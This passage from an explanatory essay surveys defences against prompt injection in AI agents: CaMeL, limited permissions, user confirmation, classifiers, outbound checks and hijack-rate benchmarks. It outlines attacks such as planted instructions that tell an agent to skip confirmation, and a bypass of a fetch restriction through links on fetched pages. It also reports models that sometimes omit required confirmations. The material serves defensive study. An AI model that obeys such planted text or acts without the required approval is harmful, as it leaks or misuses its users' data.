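5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy. It might refuse, for example, to send private mail to an address that came from a web page.

The owner's request for private emails fails because the program has no step that collects them. Even if the quarantined model obeys the sentence, it can only return something other than the bus time. CaMeL needs the tags because an attacker could still change the data that the plan uses. If the walker had asked the agent to send a document to the address on a page, an attacker could change the address without changing the plan. Willison's two models alone wouldn't stop that, but a policy on recipients could.

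*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, with comparable task performance. More importantly, the protection doesn't require a model to recognise an attack. Pant and colleagues' theorem about models that can't separate instructions from data doesn't rule out this kind of design, because ordinary software makes the final decision.

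CaMeL works best when the agent can plan the whole task before it reads anything. It suits the bus timetable task but not a request to follow the README of an unfamiliar project, where the user wants outside text to determine the steps. Somebody also has to write the security policies. If they are too loose, data leaks, and if they are too strict, the agent refuses ordinary work.

Teams of agents have a similar difficulty. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers several CaMeL agents that work together, where each agent receives content from another as tool output. CaMeL treats that content as untrusted and keeps it from influencing what the receiving agent does. This contains an injection, but presumably it also keeps one agent from giving another a legitimate instruction that way.

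CaMeL also does not protect the content of an answer. If the walker asks for a summary, the quarantined model could still add praise for otters at the end. A false bus time would still go to Sam as planned.

### Limiting sites, logins and tools

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, but a user can limit what an existing agent has access to. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Many tasks don't need both. An agent that only compares footpaths can work in a browser with no accounts logged in and no access to email. Rehberger's attack on OpenAI's Operator depended on the user being logged in to another site.

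Removing a tool can help even when the model obeys an attacker. In Kao and colleagues' README tests, for example, OpenDevin's sandbox blocked the leak. Limiting which sites an agent may visit also reduces its exposure, but it can still encounter text written by strangers on the allowed sites.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also recommends giving an agent specific instructions instead of broad access and a vague request. If a user tells an agent to handle their inbox however it sees fit, the model has to work out which actions belong to the task, and it can mistake a planted instruction for one of them. A specific request, such as "Reply to Sam's message about Saturday", makes that mistake less likely.

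All these limits make the agent less useful. If the walker wants it to book a room, pay for it and email Sam, the agent needs a login, a payment method and access to the mailbox. Eriksen, one of the experts Fortune interviewed, argues that AI browsers are risky because people delegate authority to a system without strong isolation or clear permissions. Unlike an ordinary browser, which displays a stranger's page, an AI browser may also let the page influence what it does next.

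Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together, as in HiddenLayer's second attack on Cursor. A developer who reviews tools one by one could easily approve both tools that the attack combined.

### Asking the user first

The software can also hold an action, such as a payment, a message or a file deletion, until the user has seen a description of it and agreed. If the agent tries to forward 200 emails to a stranger, the user can refuse, whether or not the model detected anything wrong with the page.

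Confirmation protects the user only if the agent asks for it. OpenAI scored its GPT-5.6 Sol model on confirmations while operating a computer, giving it 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones, according to Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*. If these are the shares of cases in which the model asked when it should have, it skipped about one general confirmation in 14. An attacker may also try to persuade the model not to ask, as whoever wrote one README in Nakibly and Babo's scan did. It is therefore safer for software to require confirmation than for the model to decide whether to request it.

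The other weak point is the user. A person who has approved 99 harmless requests will probably approve the hundredth without reading it closely. Some people turn the requests off, and Odson and Morris suspect that many Cursor users permanently approve very broad kinds of command. Even a careful user may not recognise a harmful action, especially one that looks like an ordinary setup step.

So companies have begun to automate part of the decision. In Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code, a classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A second layer, called prompt injection probes, inspects incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it, so an attack has to get past both. Automation avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but a classifier can still be wrong, including about what the user would have wanted.

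### Checking what leaves

Many of the worst attacks end with the agent sending private data to the attacker. The software can therefore check everything the agent sends, including web addresses, form fields and messages, for information from the user's files or conversation. If it finds any, it can block the transfer or show the user exactly what would be sent and where.

Anthropic uses a simpler defence, which is to let Claude fetch only addresses already in the conversation. Ayush Paul got around this with links on fetched pages, so Anthropic stopped the fetch tool from following those links. That makes browsing harder, since people usually browse by following links.

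A check that looks for matching text will miss private data that the agent has reworded or summarised. CaMeL does better here because its tags record where information came from, so it doesn't have to recognise the words. Either kind of check has to let some private data through, because a hotel can't take a booking without a name. Neither helps if the planted instruction is to delete the walker's files, because deleting them doesn't require sending any data out.

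### Hijack rates for complete agents

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. The table shows its September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1. It has since released Fable 5.2. "With safeguards" means auto mode in the browser tests and only the prompt injection probes in the other tests.

| Setting | How the attacks were made | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
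|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Tested on Claude Opus 4.7, then reused | 10 in each of 110 environments | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated attacker, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | Automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
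| Coding, stronger attacker | Longer training on more varied attacks, again for the same scenarios | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The last two rows cover the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but the rate without safeguards is six times as high with the stronger attacker. For Opus 5 the difference was even larger, from 2.68% to 90.93%. A low hijack rate can therefore mean either that the model is hard to fool or that the attacker wasn't very good. Anthropic considers the stronger test more generous to the attacker than any realistic situation, because real attackers don't know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. That seems fair for most websites, but somebody attacking a popular coding agent can buy a copy and practise on it.

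Fable 5.1's coding results also depend on a different safeguard. When a classifier flagged a request as possible hacking, the system sent it to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The stronger attacker succeeded only against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. But the classifier had let those requests through, so they may have contained weaker attacks. In any case, customers use the whole system, including the fallback model.

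Zero successes in the browser test is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27% if the 1,100 attempts were independent, or nearer 2.7% if repeated attempts in the same environment added no information. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. On the day Anthropic published these results, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was working as designed.

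Anthropic's results are hard to compare even with its own earlier ones. In the late 2025 browser test, the attacker adapted its text and had 100 attempts per environment, so the 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 came from a harder test than the 0% for Fable 5.1. The earlier test still shows how much the quality of a safeguard matters, because the previous safeguards only reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%.

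Tests in which the models operate a computer may allow a better comparison. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, and that by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures would match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14, with or without the probes. If the tests were similar, this is a large improvement in seven months.

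OpenAI has published much less. According to a VentureBeat comparison, it gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Tabbit reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on attacks through search and function calls. If the second figure is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9% succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern, with few failures when attacks came through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls its newer GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than Sol.

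VentureBeat found no prompt injection results from Google for the Gemini 3 models it compared. The main basis for comparing Google with the others is therefore the Gray Swan benchmark, which tests a fixed set of attacks. Its 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash isn't directly comparable with the 9% for Sol, because the 9.2% is the chance of success within 15 attempts, while the 9% comes from a different test that may have allowed only one.

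### What a 1% success rate means

If each hostile page has an independent 1% chance of hijacking an agent, the agent's chance of resisting 100 such pages is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 300 pages.

Real encounters with planted instructions are not independent, because a few dozen templates account for nearly all the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. A model that ignores a template once will usually ignore it again, so meeting 100 copies of that template is not much more dangerous than meeting one.

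Even different attacks on the same model aren't fully independent. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results by number of attempts.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The simple calculation works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Fable 5.1's coding test has the same pattern. If attacks had the same 9.26% success rate in every scenario, at least one should have succeeded in practically every scenario within 200 attempts, but none did in nine of the 40.

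This is reassuring for someone whose agent already resists the common attacks, but less so for the company that runs the agent, because an attack that works on one user will probably work on many others with the same model and permissions.

Most people's agents will also take a long time to encounter 100 hostile pages. If h is the share of pages that are hostile, s the chance that a hostile page succeeds, and n the number of pages an agent reads, the chance of at least one hijack is

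R = 1 − (1 − hs)ⁿ

again assuming independence. At Khodayari and colleagues' rate of eight bad pages in a million, an agent that reads 100 random pages a day would need more than 340 years to encounter 100 bad ones. With s at 1%, its risk over a year is about 0.3%, and most of those hijacks would produce nonsense, not theft.

If one page in 1,000 were hostile, a hypothetical rate for riskier browsing, the yearly risk would rise to about 31%. Even at the lower rate, a company whose agents read 100 million random pages a day could expect about eight successful injections daily.

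### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that the company considers firm guarantees "challenging" and relies on finding new attacks quickly, retraining its models and adjusting its other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that this category of vulnerability may never be fully mitigated, and said defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact.

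Optimists can accept all of this and still think that agents will become safe enough to use, just as people use email every day without a guarantee against fraud. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's later test of 110 environments, no attack succeeded against three models with auto mode on, though attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.09% of the time without it. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. An attacker now needs to find an unusual attack, get an agent to read it, and then get past limits on what that agent can do.

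The stronger coding attacker is the best reason not to go further than that. Opus 5 had the near-perfect browser result, but this attacker succeeded against it in about 91% of attempts without safeguards and 18% with them. It would be reasonable to let such an agent search for bus times unattended, but not to let it run a stranger's code on a computer that holds company passwords, unless something other than the model protects them.

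### Defences against false claims

None of these defences stops the false claim that there is a ferry. The page contains no instructions, the assistant can read it without logging in, and telling the walker about a ferry doesn't require approval. The assistant can reduce the danger only by checking the claim or giving the walker a way to check it.

An assistant could check an important claim by searching for other pages that mention it and working out which of them have information of their own. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in 100. If one copied the other, they will be wrong together one time in ten, so the second source adds nothing. An assistant that only counted pages would therefore have treated the Pravda network as dozens of independent sources, when its sites mostly repeat the same Russian ones.

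The evidence for tracing claims to their origin is encouraging but indirect. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, the chatbots did not cite the network on widely debunked claims, where better sources existed. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude warned in one answer that only Russian state media had reported the claim. Neither group tested a system designed to trace claims this way. Such a system would need extra searches and take longer.

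Comparing sources also can't verify a claim that appears on only one page. The assistant can say that it found the ferry mentioned on only one page and found no operator's timetable, and suggest phoning before setting out. In Search Engine World's test, half of the assistants that repeated the battery complaint gave a similar warning.

Citations let users check where a claim came from. A link next to the ferry time would show the walker that the time came from a stranger's page about a footpath, which might prompt them to look elsewhere. But a citation can make a false claim look better supported than it is, and it helps only if the user opens the link and can judge the source. Linking to the exact saved text instead of the live page would at least show the user what the model read. The published tests of false claims measured what chatbots said, not whether citations helped people notice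 mistakes.

On Wikipedia, an assistant could also check the edit history to find the revision that added the ferry and see whether the editor gave a source. If the change was only an hour old, the assistant could prefer the previous version. Carlini and colleagues' reversion times suggest that waiting a day would avoid most of the bad edits that editors catch, but they did not test this on search answers. If no editor noticed the false ferry, it would also look more trustworthy the longer it stayed on the page.

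GitHub also keeps a history of changes, but a repository's owner controls much of it and can invent one, as the attackers Island described did. Most independent websites publish no history. An assistant could look for older copies of the footpath page in a web archive, which might show that the mention of the ferry was added last Tuesday, but not whether the ferry exists.
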